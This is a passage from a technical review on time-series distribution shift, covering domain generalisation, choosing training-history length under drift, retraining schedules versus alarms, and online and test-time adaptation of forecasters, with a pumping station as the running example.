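Adaptation needs recordings from the target. Domain generalisation does without them and tries to train a model that will work on any similar machine or person. Most such methods need to know which domain each training window came from. **DIVERSIFY**, first published in 2023, finds the domains itself. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSIFY*, observe that even one person's data can contain several distributions, for instance because muscle signals change over time. The method has four steps and repeats the last three:

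1. Cut the stream into fixed-length windows and treat each as belonging to a single sub-domain.
2. Train the features to recognise every combination of sub-domain and activity. With $K$ sub-domains and $C$ activities there are $K \times C$ combinations. In the first round, all windows share one sub-domain.
3. Group the windows into $K$ new sub-domains that differ as much as possible. An adversarial network removes information about the activity, so that the groups do not simply become "walking" and "sitting".
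4. Train the activity classifier while a second adversarial network removes information about the sub-domain.

Steps 3 and 4 seem to work against each other, because one exaggerates differences that the other removes. Lu and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error $\varepsilon_Q$ in an unseen domain $Q$:

$$\varepsilon_Q \le \lambda' + \sum_i \varphi_i\,\varepsilon_{P_i} + \tfrac12 \min_{S \in \mathcal{O}} d(S, Q) + \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} d(P_i, P_j).$$

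Here the $P_i$ are the sub-domains with weights $\varphi_i$, $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda'$ is the error of an ideal model for all of them. $\mathcal{O}$ contains every distribution that is no further from the weighted mixture than the sub-domains are from each other. Spreading the sub-domains apart enlarges $\mathcal{O}$, which makes it more likely to contain a distribution close to $Q$. Step 4 then reduces the last term. But both steps change the features in which $d$ is measured, so the bound motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

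The experiments on activity recognition measured accuracy under four kinds of shift:

| Test data | Ordinary training | Best other method | DIVERSIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 75.7% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| New sensor position on the body | 30.6% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| New dataset | 33.3% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| New person, after training on only one | 50.2% | 55.9% | 61.7% |

The gain is largest for new datasets, where people, devices and positions all change. Transfer to a new sensor position remains largely unsolved. An arm and a leg move differently during the same activity, and removing the differences between sub-domains cannot provide the missing information about how the new body part moves.

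The comparison favours DIVERSIFY in two ways. Lu and colleagues chose the value of $K$ between 2 and 10 that performed best on the shifted data, which a real user could not do. They also gave random domain labels to competing methods that require them, although the real labels (person, position or dataset) were available. These choices could easily explain the gains of one to two points over the best competitor, but they are less likely to explain the ten-point gain on new datasets.

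### Unknown classes and pretrained models

A new machine may also have faults that never occurred on the old one, and its operator may not have access to the old machine's data. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested four adaptation methods under these conditions in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*. They used two activity datasets and one of sleep recordings, and combined each method with four ordinary networks and three pretrained models. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on known classes and on unknown ones, so a model must do well on both to score highly. They did not include SEA++ or DIVERSIFY.

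A pretrained model came first in only two of the 12 combinations of method and dataset. Keeping the source data helped more than pretraining. UniJDOT, which uses the source data during adaptation, reached best scores of 82.5, 61.2 and 55.6 on the three datasets, compared with 64.6, 53.7 and 49.5 for the best methods without source data.

The confidence threshold had the largest effect. Three of the four methods label a window unknown if the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but only a very narrow range of thresholds works well on time series. Mussard and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one that splits the confidence scores for the unlabelled target data into two groups. In the most extreme case, this raised the score of the pretrained model Mantis from 8.5 to 59.6.

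### Tuning without target labels

All these methods have settings to choose, such as the weight of the alignment loss. Many researchers have chosen them with the target labels that the method is supposed to do without. In the list that Ragab and colleagues compiled of 11 adaptation methods, six had originally relied on target labels for tuning. Ragab and colleagues compared this practice with three more realistic ones:

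- Source risk selects the model with the lowest error on held-out source data.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) also uses source data, but gives more weight to windows that resemble the target.
- Few-shot risk uses five labelled target windows per class.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the 11 methods:

| Dataset | Source risk | DEV | Few-shot | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
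| Activities (UCIHAR) | 85.2 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Activities (WISDM) | 53.3 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| Activities (HHAR) | 72.4 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Sleep stages | 59.7 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Machine faults | 77.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 83.8 |

Tuning with target labels instead of source risk raised the average score by about three points, as much as many new methods gain over their predecessors. It can also change the ranking, as on WISDM, where the best method was DANN with target labels but CoDATS with source risk. The choice of tuning criterion can matter far more for individual methods. On machine faults, DSAN scored 52.6 with source risk and 80.1 with DEV.

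DEV, set out in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trains a classifier $r$ to estimate the probability that a window's features come from the source. With $N_s$ source and $N_t$ target windows, each held-out source window gets the weight

$$w = \frac{N_s}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r},$$

and DEV averages the weighted errors, with a correction that reduces their variance. If labels depend on windows in the same way in both domains, this average estimates the target error. But it breaks down when the source contains hardly any windows like those in the target. In the example of the reversed correlation, a source reading of (1, −1) would have a weight of about 13,000, and the variance of the weights is infinite. DEV computes its weights from the features after alignment, where the domains should be closer, but Ragab and colleagues still found it unstable on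 small datasets.

*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists reverse validation as another option. The adapted model labels the target windows, then a second model is trained on these labels and tested on the labelled source data. This doubles the training, so *SKADA-Bench* (2024) omits a similar score for neural networks.

None of these scores measures how well a model recognises new classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) therefore tunes on separate pairs of domains with target labels, as do Mussard and colleagues. An operator with several labelled stations can do the same by treating one of them as the unlabelled target and choosing the settings that work best there. With only one labelled station, it is worth labelling a few windows from the new one, for example five for each of three pump states, or 15 in total.

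## How much past data to learn from

Anyone fitting a model to data from a pumping station has to decide how far back the training data should go. The best balance between enough data and current data depends on how fast the process drifts, and that rate also changes.

### The trade-off for a mean

The simplest case is estimating the current mean of one signal, for example to set the normal level for an alarm. Suppose the readings have independent noise with standard deviation $s$, and the true mean moves by at most $d$ per step. The average of the last $k$ readings then has a random error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. The oldest of these readings dates from a time when the mean may have been almost $kd$ away from its present value, so drift adds an error of at most $kd$. Together they give

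$$E(k) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} + kd.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

$$-\frac{s}{2k^{3/2}} + d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^* = \left(\frac{s}{2d}\right)^{2/3}.$$

(If the mean moves steadily in one direction, its average lags by only about $kd/2$. The best history is then 1.6 times as long, but it depends on $d$ in the same way.)

With $s = 1$, three speeds of drift give the following errors:

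| Drift per step | Best *k* | Error with the best *k* | Error with *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000625 | 400 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| 0.0005 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.004 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A history of 100 readings is the right length only for the drift rate in the middle row. When the drift is eight times as fast, the error is 0.50, and outdated readings cause 0.40 of that. When the drift is one-eighth as fast, noise causes nearly all of the error, and using 300 more readings would have reduced it. An impeller that wears slowly for a year and then quickly for a month could drift at all three rates, so no fixed length suits it.

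The same trade-off applies to whole models. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, bound the error of classifiers trained on the last $r$ examples. The random error is of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ and the drift error is of order $r\Delta$, where $\nu$ measures how flexible the class of models is and $\Delta$ limits how much the distribution changes per step. The best $r$ grows as $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, so a class eight times as flexible needs about twice the history.

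### Cutting the history when two parts differ

These formulas require the speed of drift, which engineers rarely know. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the need for it by lengthening the history until the data contradict it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for a stream of numbers such as a model's errors. In its basic form, for values between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

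1. Add the newest value to the history.
2. Split the history into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, at every possible point.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least $\varepsilon$ at any split, drop the oldest values and test again.

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray from its mean:

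$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}.$$

If the mean has been constant throughout the history, ADWIN discards older data at any given step with probability at most $\delta$. If the true means on the two sides of some split differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, it discards the older side with probability at least $1-\delta$. A faster version, ADWIN2, stores summaries instead of single values and tests only some of the splits.

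If a classifier's error rate jumps from 10% to 40% after 1,000 readings, the difference of 0.3 exceeds ADWIN's threshold after about 90 new readings, with $\delta = 0.002$. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 7,000 readings on each side of the split. ADWIN detects large jumps quickly but can miss slow drift for a long time. It also compares only averages. If errors move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5 and ADWIN keeps the whole history.

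### Choosing a length without knowing the drift

Mazzetto and Upfal's method chooses how much history to use by testing whether doubling it would help, rather than by trying to detect a change. Starting with $r = 1$, the algorithm compares the last $r$ observations with the last $2r$. For a family of models, it uses the largest difference between any model's average losses on the two samples. If this difference is below four times a bound on the random error, the algorithm doubles $r$ and repeats the comparison. Otherwise, it stops and returns $r$.

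With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any fixed $r$, even one chosen with advance knowledge of the drift. If there is no drift, the algorithm uses at least half the record and loses almost no accuracy. The guarantee requires independent observations and a family of models for which a computer can find that largest difference. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to find it for certain classification and regression problems, but doing so is impractical for a large neural network.

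The constants are also large. For the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, with standard inequalities and a failure probability of 5%, the stopping threshold at $r = 1{,}024$ is about 0.51. The two averages can differ by at most 0.5, because the longer sample contains the shorter one, so the algorithm cannot stop before $r = 2{,}048$, however large the change. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then the proof no longer applies.

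Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare each candidate length with all shorter ones. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the average over the last $k$ periods and $\hat\psi_k$ an estimate of its random error, computed from the observed variance. The estimated drift error is

$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\Big)_+,$$

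where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Only the part of a difference that noise cannot explain counts as drift. The method chooses the $k$ with the smallest $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$.

As an example, let a mean have jumped from 0 to 1 exactly 64 readings ago. Take $\hat\psi_k = 1/\sqrt{k}$, ignore random variation in the averages and consider three lengths:

| *k* | Average | Estimated random error | Estimated drift error | Sum |
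|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

The method picks 64, the longest history that contains no old data. Han and colleagues prove that the method does as well as the best fixed length, up to logarithmic factors. If the drift is at most $d$ per step, its error is therefore of order $d^{1/3}$, as in the derivation above, and the method doesn't need to know $d$. The proof assumes independent batches of data and bounded values, though the bound can be relaxed if extreme values are rare enough.

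The same calculation can be used to choose between models. If the values are the differences between two models' losses on the same data, the sign of the estimated mean shows which model is currently better. An operator could train one model on the last week and another on the last three months, then compare them on held-out readings. For more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament.

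*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) represents the sequence by wavelets, which are short wave-like components of different durations, and removes those that look like noise. This amounts to averaging over long stretches where the mean is steady and short ones where it changes, without explicitly choosing a length.

### What correlated readings do to the guarantees

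The guarantees for ADWIN and for the methods of Mazzetto and Upfal and Han and colleagues rest on independence. Sensor readings taken a second apart are anything but independent. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long average is larger than for independent readings by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the factor is 19, so 1,000 readings contain as much information about the mean as about 53 independent ones. In the example with $s = 1$ and $d = 0.0005$, the best history length increases from 100 readings to about 270.

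Methods that assume independent readings err in the opposite direction and keep discarding data that the estimate needs. Suppose a test cuts the history when two long stretches differ by four standard errors. If the readings are independent, chance produces such a difference about once in 16,000 comparisons. With $\rho = 0.9$, the true standard error is 4.4 times the calculated one, and chance produces such a difference in more than a third of comparisons. Natural variation over time similarly made the sensor-shift test by Kulinski and colleagues raise an alarm on every unshuffled recording.

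Averaging over each pumping cycle reduces the problem. With a 13-minute cycle, this gives about 110 values a day, which are much less correlated than readings a second apart. Subtracting the usual value for the time of day also helps, because inflow follows a daily rhythm. Neither step makes the data fully independent, so engineers should check the false-alarm rate on data from a period when they know nothing changed.

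### Prediction intervals under drift

Forecasts often come with an interval that should contain the true value with a given probability, say 90%. A common way to set its width is to collect the model's past absolute errors on data not used for training, find the value $q$ that 90% of them fall below, and report the forecast plus or minus $q$. The forecaster must choose how many past errors to use.

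If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then $q = 1.64$. If the standard deviation doubles, for instance because a valve has begun to stick, an interval of this width contains the true value 59% of the time. When half of the errors in the history come from after the change, $q$ rises to about 2.6 and coverage rises to 81%. Using only the new errors would give the right width on average, but with 25 new errors, coverage typically varies by about six percentage points either way.

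Han, Huang and Wang (2024) adapt their method to this problem in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*. For each candidate history, they calculate $q$ and check what share of the errors in every shorter, more recent history falls below it. For example, if the target is 90% but the share is 59% among the last 100 errors, the longer history is out of date. After subtracting an allowance for noise, the method again picks the length with the smallest sum of estimated drift and random error.

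The guarantee is about coverage at the present moment, and it holds with high probability for the particular errors collected. It requires independent batches of errors, a continuous error distribution, and a model trained on other data, but the errors need not be bounded or follow a known distribution. Forecasting several steps ahead violates independence in another way. A forecaster that predicts the next five minutes every second produces 300 overlapping forecasts, so one unexpected surge of sewage affects many errors at once.

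Other methods that Han and colleagues discuss adjust the interval continually, for example by widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit. Such a rule can keep the long-run share of misses near 10% even for dependent data. But it allows many misses in a row after a change if enough hits at other times balance them, so the long-run share is of little use to an operator during a storm.

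### Waiting for enough data after a sudden change

After a sudden change, the old data may be nearly useless for training. Retraining at once gives the model too few new examples, but waiting too long leaves the outdated model in use. In *When to Retrain After Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose CALIPER, a test for when to retrain. It starts after a separate detector, such as ADWIN, raises an alarm, and it does not train the forecaster itself.

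The idea is that in a process governed by a stable rule, similar states lead to similar next states. If the sump is at 1.2 metres and filling, the best guide to the next reading is what happened at other times when it was near 1.2 metres and filling. Once the new data contain enough such neighbours, they should suffice for training. At each new reading, CALIPER does the following:

1. Normalise the data since the alarm and list the observed transitions from one reading to the next. Hold back the latest transition as a test.
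2. Give each earlier transition the weight $w_i = e^{-\theta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its distance from the test reading, divided by the average distance. A larger $\theta$ concentrates the weight on close neighbours.
3. Check whether there are enough neighbours at the largest $\theta$. The effective sample size $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ must reach a set multiple of $d+1$, where $d$ is now the number of sensors.
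4. For each $\theta$ on a fixed list, fit a weighted linear regression, predict the held-back reading and add the error to a running total.
5. Start retraining when the totals never rise from one $\theta$ to the next larger one.

The effective sample size is 100 for 100 equally weighted transitions, but only about ten if just ten of them have noticeable weight. CALIPER waits longer when there are more sensors, since $d + 1$ is 4 for three sensors and 53 for the hydraulic pump's 52 variables.

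Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with learning from a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings, using data from human motion, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. The best fixed amount varied widely. For a simple neural network, 512 readings gave the lowest error of the three on the chemical plant but the highest on human motion. CALIPER's error was close to that of the best fixed amount in most cases and lower on human motion. CALIPER also usually beat small continual updates without retraining, except with a transformer on the car data.

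The theory is weaker than the results. It allows for correlated readings if the dependence fades quickly enough, but it proves only that data passing the test follow a more regular local pattern than data failing it. The inference that retraining on passing data will succeed is heuristic. CALIPER also ignores which model will use the data, although the bound above implies that more flexible models need more data. If a process follows the same linear rule everywhere, close neighbours are no better a guide than distant ones, so the test may keep failing even when there is already plenty of data. The pumping station should suit the test better because its behaviour changes abruptly at the upper and lower marks.

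### Short and long histories side by side

In the experiment mentioned at the start, from *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, a model with a training history of 100 readings recovered faster than one with 2,000 but was less accurate in the end. The length of the history made little difference before the change, because every model started from the same kind of pretraining. A model with 1,000 readings had the second-best final accuracy, clearly behind the one with 2,000, but recovered considerably faster.

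The shortest-history model may have recovered faster partly because it updated more often. In this method, a model with a history of $W$ readings updates only every $W$ readings, so the shortest-history model trained 20 times as often as the longest. A model with a longer history might have recovered sooner if it had updated every 100 readings, but the experiment did not test this.

The full method uses ten models with histories of different lengths, typically between 1,000 and 3,000 readings. This avoids committing to one length but requires training and storing ten models.

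### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. Suppose each retraining costs $c$ and, between retrainings, the loss per step grows by $g$ with every step. With an interval of $P$ steps, the average cost per step is

$$\frac{c}{P} + \frac{gP}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad P^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g}}.$$

With $c = 50$ and $g = 0.0001$, the best interval is 1,000 steps. If the model degrades four times as fast, the best interval is 500 steps and the cost is 0.20 per step. Keeping the 1,000-step interval would cost 0.25 per step, only a quarter more. So if the decline is gradual, a schedule can be far from ideal and still work reasonably well. After a sudden failure, though, it may leave a useless model running for almost a whole interval.

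In the largest comparison, retraining after an alarm usually did worse than retraining on a fixed schedule, even though it should handle that case better. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a linear classifier, a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both kinds of alarm after abrupt and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. Alarms did better only when two states kept alternating.

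One alarm used the average of the last 200 errors and often used up its retrainings before the change happened. The normal error rate was 23.8%, so an average of 200 independent errors has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The threshold of 27% was only about one standard deviation higher, so noise was bound to cross it. Dasari had calibrated the threshold to avoid false alarms on one random stream, but it produced them on others. The other alarm, ADWIN, missed gradual drift and left many of its retrainings unused. These results are evidence against poorly calibrated alarms more than against alarms in general.

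Delays also affected retraining schedules. If 20 retrainings are planned over 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps to train and deploy, and they cannot overlap, every second one is missed.

Dasari's results do not transfer directly to sensor forecasting because the synthetic readings were independent and the true labels arrived immediately. Dasari excluded a pump dataset because the classifier was over 99.97% accurate both before and after the simulated change, and a wind-farm dataset also proved unsuitable.

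Evidence from real time series points the same way, but the differences are smaller. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested a reconstruction-based detector on 67 series of web traffic and 17 series of server measurements. They retrained it either weekly or daily, depending on the dataset, or only when a drift detector reported a change. That detector, FEDD, compares features such as variance and autocorrelation between an earlier and a recent stretch of data. The training history was either everything recorded so far or a recent stretch of constant length. The table gives the F1 scores:

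| Data | Never retrained | All data, schedule | All data, alarm | Recent data, schedule | Recent data, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Servers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

For this detector, any retraining was better than none, and the schedule did at least as well as the alarm in every comparison. The detector did better when retrained on recent data than on the full history. Retraining did not help another detector, which looks for anomalies in the frequencies of a signal. On web traffic, it scored 0.25 without retraining, 0.21 when retrained on all data and 0.19 when retrained on recent data. Only the drop to 0.19 was statistically significant. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that discarding old data removed information about those frequencies.

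Alarms are useful mainly because they save work. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof et al., 2025) studied a model at the bank ING that forecasts processor and memory use two weeks ahead, with a separate copy for each of 16 series. The bank retrained every copy monthly, which would become expensive with thousands of machines. Retraining only after FEDD detected a change gave similar accuracy in most cases, but monthly retraining was better for series that changed quickly.

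An alarm based on the data alone can also trigger retraining that brings no benefit. In a set of card transactions that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 input variables had shifted, yet the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses recent forecast errors to decide when to retrain. It trains a trigger to recognise patterns of error that preceded past losses of accuracy. It also describes an older alternative, CARA, which retrains when the expected cost of keeping the old model exceeds the cost of a new one.

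At a pumping station, the maintenance log records some of the most important changes, such as when a technician replaced a pump or recalibrated a sensor, so detecting them doesn't require a statistical alarm. The operator can start the training data at the date of the change and keep the regular retraining schedule for wear and other changes that nobody records.

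## Updating a forecaster after deployment

Between retrainings, a forecaster runs on old parameters. The alternative is to update them slightly on each new stretch of data. This suits forecasting because the sensors eventually record the true values, whereas an anomaly detector rarely receives labels showing which of its alarms were right.

A forecaster can be updated after deployment in two ways. In online learning, the forecaster itself keeps training on new data. In test-time adaptation, it stays frozen to protect what it learned from a long training history, and only small modules on its input or output learn from the new data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, tried both on iTransformer, using hourly transformer temperatures (ETTh1) and a horizon of 720 steps. The squared error was 0.786 without updates,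 0.832 when all the model's weights were updated, and 0.704 when two small modules were trained around the frozen model.

### Training on the test values

A forecast with a horizon of 96 steps, made after reading $t$, covers readings $t+1$ to $t+96$. The first arrives one step later, but nobody can score the whole forecast until 96 steps have passed. That takes 13 minutes with the pumping station's eight-second readings and four days with hourly data.

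In early experiments on online learning, researchers ignored this wait. After every step, they updated the model on all 96 target values of the previous forecast and then tested it on the next one. The previous forecast covers readings $t$ to $t+95$ and the next one covers $t+1$ to $t+96$, so the model had already trained on 95 of the 96 values in the test. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, point out that the procedure follows a convention from online classification, where each label arrives before the next example. In the forecasting experiments, the target values were available for the update because the model's input ended 95 steps before the present, which meant that 95 of the 96 values it was supposed to forecast were already known.

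A random walk shows how much such a leak can achieve. Let each reading equal the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best honest forecast for every future step is the latest reading. Compare it with a crude model that always forecasts the mean of the 96 target values it last trained on:

| Forecast for the next 96 steps | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Latest reading (best possible) | 48.5 |
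| Mean of the latest fully observed target | 80.0 |
| Mean of the leaked target | 16.0 |

The leak makes the crude model appear three times as accurate as the best possible forecast, but without it the model has five times the error.

Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the difference on real data with three forecasters. FSNet, from *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), converts recent gradients into quick weight changes and has a memory for recurring patterns. OneNet combines one forecaster for patterns over time with another for relations between variables, and, as *Learning with Calibration* (2025) explains, adjusts their weights by reinforcement learning. The third was PatchTST with plain gradient updates. These are the squared errors on the ETTh2 transformer temperatures:

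| Forecaster | Horizon 24, leaked | Horizon 24, delayed | Horizon 96, leaked | Horizon 96, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 1.087 | 6.213 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 0.993 | 8.257 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 4.367 | 5.770 |

Removing the leak reversed the ranking at horizon 96. OneNet had appeared more than four times as accurate as PatchTST, but it was the least accurate of the three models when it was updated only after the targets became available. Across all datasets and models, delaying the targets raised the error by an average of 107%.

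Drift during the horizon makes the latest complete example out of date. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to this drift, but it is only part of the explanation. In the random walk, the gap between leaked and delayed updates is 400%, even though the rule that generates the next reading never changes. The experiment cannot distinguish the harm of training on old targets from the benefit of training on leaked answers.

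### Online learning without the leak

Lau and colleagues repeated the usual online updates with properly delayed targets. They also tested their own method, DSOF, and models that received no updates after training:

| Data and horizon | Forecaster | No updates | Delayed updates | DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 1 step | DLinear | 0.470 | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| ETTh2, 1 step | PatchTST | 0.915 | 0.392 | 0.382 |
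| ETTh2, 48 steps | DLinear | 3.389 | 6.251 | 3.082 |
| ETTh2, 48 steps | PatchTST | 6.566 | 5.721 | 4.473 |
| Traffic, 48 steps | DLinear | 0.769 | 1.461 | 0.681 |
| Traffic, 48 steps | PatchTST | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.454 |

With a one-step horizon, the target arrives immediately, and updates helped on ETTh2. With a 48-step horizon, the target arrives later, and plain updates nearly doubled DLinear's error on both datasets, although they still helped PatchTST. Updates can also fail without a long delay. On Traffic with a one-step horizon, DLinear's updates diverged and its error reached about $10^{15}$.

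DSOF makes two kinds of update after each new reading. The slow update uses a random batch from a buffer of recent examples with complete targets. The fast update combines the newest reading with the main forecaster's own predictions for the rest of the horizon, so it can run before the complete target is available. This provisional target is used to train a small second network that corrects the main forecast. The error at step $j$ has weight $\gamma^{\,j-1}$, with $\gamma$ usually below 1, so predicted values further ahead count less.

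Most of the benefit comes from the slow updates. For DLinear on electricity data with a 48-step horizon, the error was 26.8 without updates, 30.7 with fast updates alone, 6.4 with slow updates alone and 6.2 with both. But even DSOF can increase the error, as it did for iTransformer on the same data, from 4.94 to 6.02.

Error was also higher with a longer input window. On ETTh2 with a 48-step horizon, DLinear's error under DSOF was 2.84 with a 24-step window and 3.55 with a 192-step window. This may be because a longer window gives the model more weights to adjust from the same few recent examples. Lau and colleagues suggest instead that examples with longer windows take longer to enter the buffer. That is less likely, because the input is already in the past when the model makes a forecast, so the wait for its target is 48 steps whatever the window length.

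Other online learners try to compensate for the delay in receiving targets by using the current input, which is available before its target. PROCEED, by Zhao and Shen, encodes both the latest example with a complete target and the current input window, then estimates the drift as the difference between the two codes. A small network converts this difference into scale factors for the forecaster's weights. The network is trained before deployment on artificial drifts, which Zhao and Shen create by shuffling historical data. PROCEED lowered the error by an average of 21.9% compared with no adaptation and 10.9% compared with other online methods. *Unmix Drift* (2026) extends the idea by keeping the differences for separate components of the signal instead of merging them first. ADAPT-Z adjusts the forecaster's internal features rather than its weights.

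All of these depend on a change being visible in the input. If a worn pump produces the same input window as before and only the future differs, the model has no difference in the input to encode.

### TAFAS step by step

Kim and colleagues' method, TAFAS, leaves the forecaster frozen and places one calibration module before it and another after it. For sensor $c$, the input module computes

$$\tilde{X}^c = X^c + \tanh(\alpha^c)\,\big(W^c X^c + b^c\big),$$

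where $X^c$ contains the sensor's $L$ readings, $W^c$ is an $L \times L$ matrix and $b^c$ holds one offset per step. The factor $\tanh(\alpha^c)$ is the gate. It lies between −1 and 1, and near zero it switches the correction off. The output module has the same form, with the forecast in place of the readings and an $H \times H$ matrix. $W^c$ and $b^c$ start at zero, so the system initially behaves exactly like the frozen forecaster.

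The method then repeats five steps:

1. Find the sensor with the strongest signal in the latest window, and take the period $p$ of its dominant frequency.
2. Collect $p+1$ consecutive windows into a batch and make a forecast from each.
3. By the time the last window is complete, the first $p$ values of the batch's first forecast have arrived. Compute the error on these values, and add the error on the latest earlier batch whose targets are all complete.
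4. Change the modules' parameters $\theta = (W, b, \alpha)$ by gradient descent on this sum, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}\big)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
5. Forecast again from all windows in the batch, and replace the values that nobody has observed yet.

At the pumping station, a 96-step window holds one cycle, so $p = 96$ and a batch has 97 windows. With a horizon of 336 steps, TAFAS waits for the first 96 values, updates the modules and revises its forecasts for the remaining 240 steps. The period estimate is coarse because a 96-step window can yield only periods of 96, 48, 32 and so on. If the cycle stretched to 128 steps, the method would probably still wait for only 96 values.

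TAFAS reduced forecast error in most of Kim and colleagues' tests, with larger reductions at long horizons. At 720 steps, the average reduction was 5.8% for iTransformer and 6.3% for DLinear. For one version of the pretrained forecaster Chronos, the error on electrical transformer temperatures recorded every 15 minutes (ETTm1) fell by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. That was still about twice DLinear's error of 0.371 on the same data without any adaptation.

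TAFAS can also make forecasts much worse, and good results with one normalisation method are little evidence that it will work with another. When iTransformer used Dish-TS for normalisation, TAFAS raised its error on exchange rates at every horizon, from 0.091 to 0.119 at 96 days and from 0.919 to 1.529 at 720 days. When iTransformer used RevIN instead, TAFAS lowered the 720-day error from 0.844 to 0.557.

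### New readings as input or as training data

TAFAS revises a frozen model's old forecasts using readings that arrived after those forecasts were made. An operator who has these readings could simply make a new forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this alternative in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (May 2026).

In the earlier 336-step example, TAFAS trains on 96 new readings after they arrive and revises steps 97 to 336 of the first forecast. The last window in the batch consists of the same 96 readings, and its ordinary forecast covers the same 240 steps. Wang and colleagues compared the errors on these shared steps for several datasets, horizons and forecasters, and found that the last window's ordinary forecast was generally better than the revised first forecast. Forecasts from many windows in the middle of the batch were also as good or better,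 even though those windows contained only some of the new readings. With batches of 25 windows, forecasts from later windows used less new data but still generally matched or beat the revised ones.

Recent values often help at least as much when they are given to the model as input as when they are used to update it. An operator who makes a fresh forecast at every step gains little from revising old ones, so the useful test for an adapter is whether it improves the newest forecast.

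*STEPS* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes the errors on the first few observed steps of a forecast and spreads them smoothly over the rest of the horizon, without gradient updates during use. It also adds a typical error pattern from earlier, completed forecasts and limits the total correction. *STEPS* lowered the error by 26.8% on average compared with the frozen model, about 13 percentage points more than the best competing adapter. But the frozen model made its forecasts before the first steps were observed, and a new forecast from the latest window might have captured part of the gain.

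Past errors can also serve as input. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TEFL*, give a small network the complete error vector $\epsilon$ of the forecast made exactly one horizon ago, and add its output to the new forecast:

$$\hat{y}' = \hat{y} + \operatorname{ReLU}(\epsilon W_1)\,W_2.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices with few parameters. The network learns during training how past errors carry over to new ones, so its weights don't need updating after deployment. If a recalibrated sensor makes every forecast too low by 2, this appears in the error vector as soon as one full horizon has passed. TEFL reduced the mean absolute error by 5 to 10% on average and by up to 19.5% under distribution shift.

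### Waiting for matured targets

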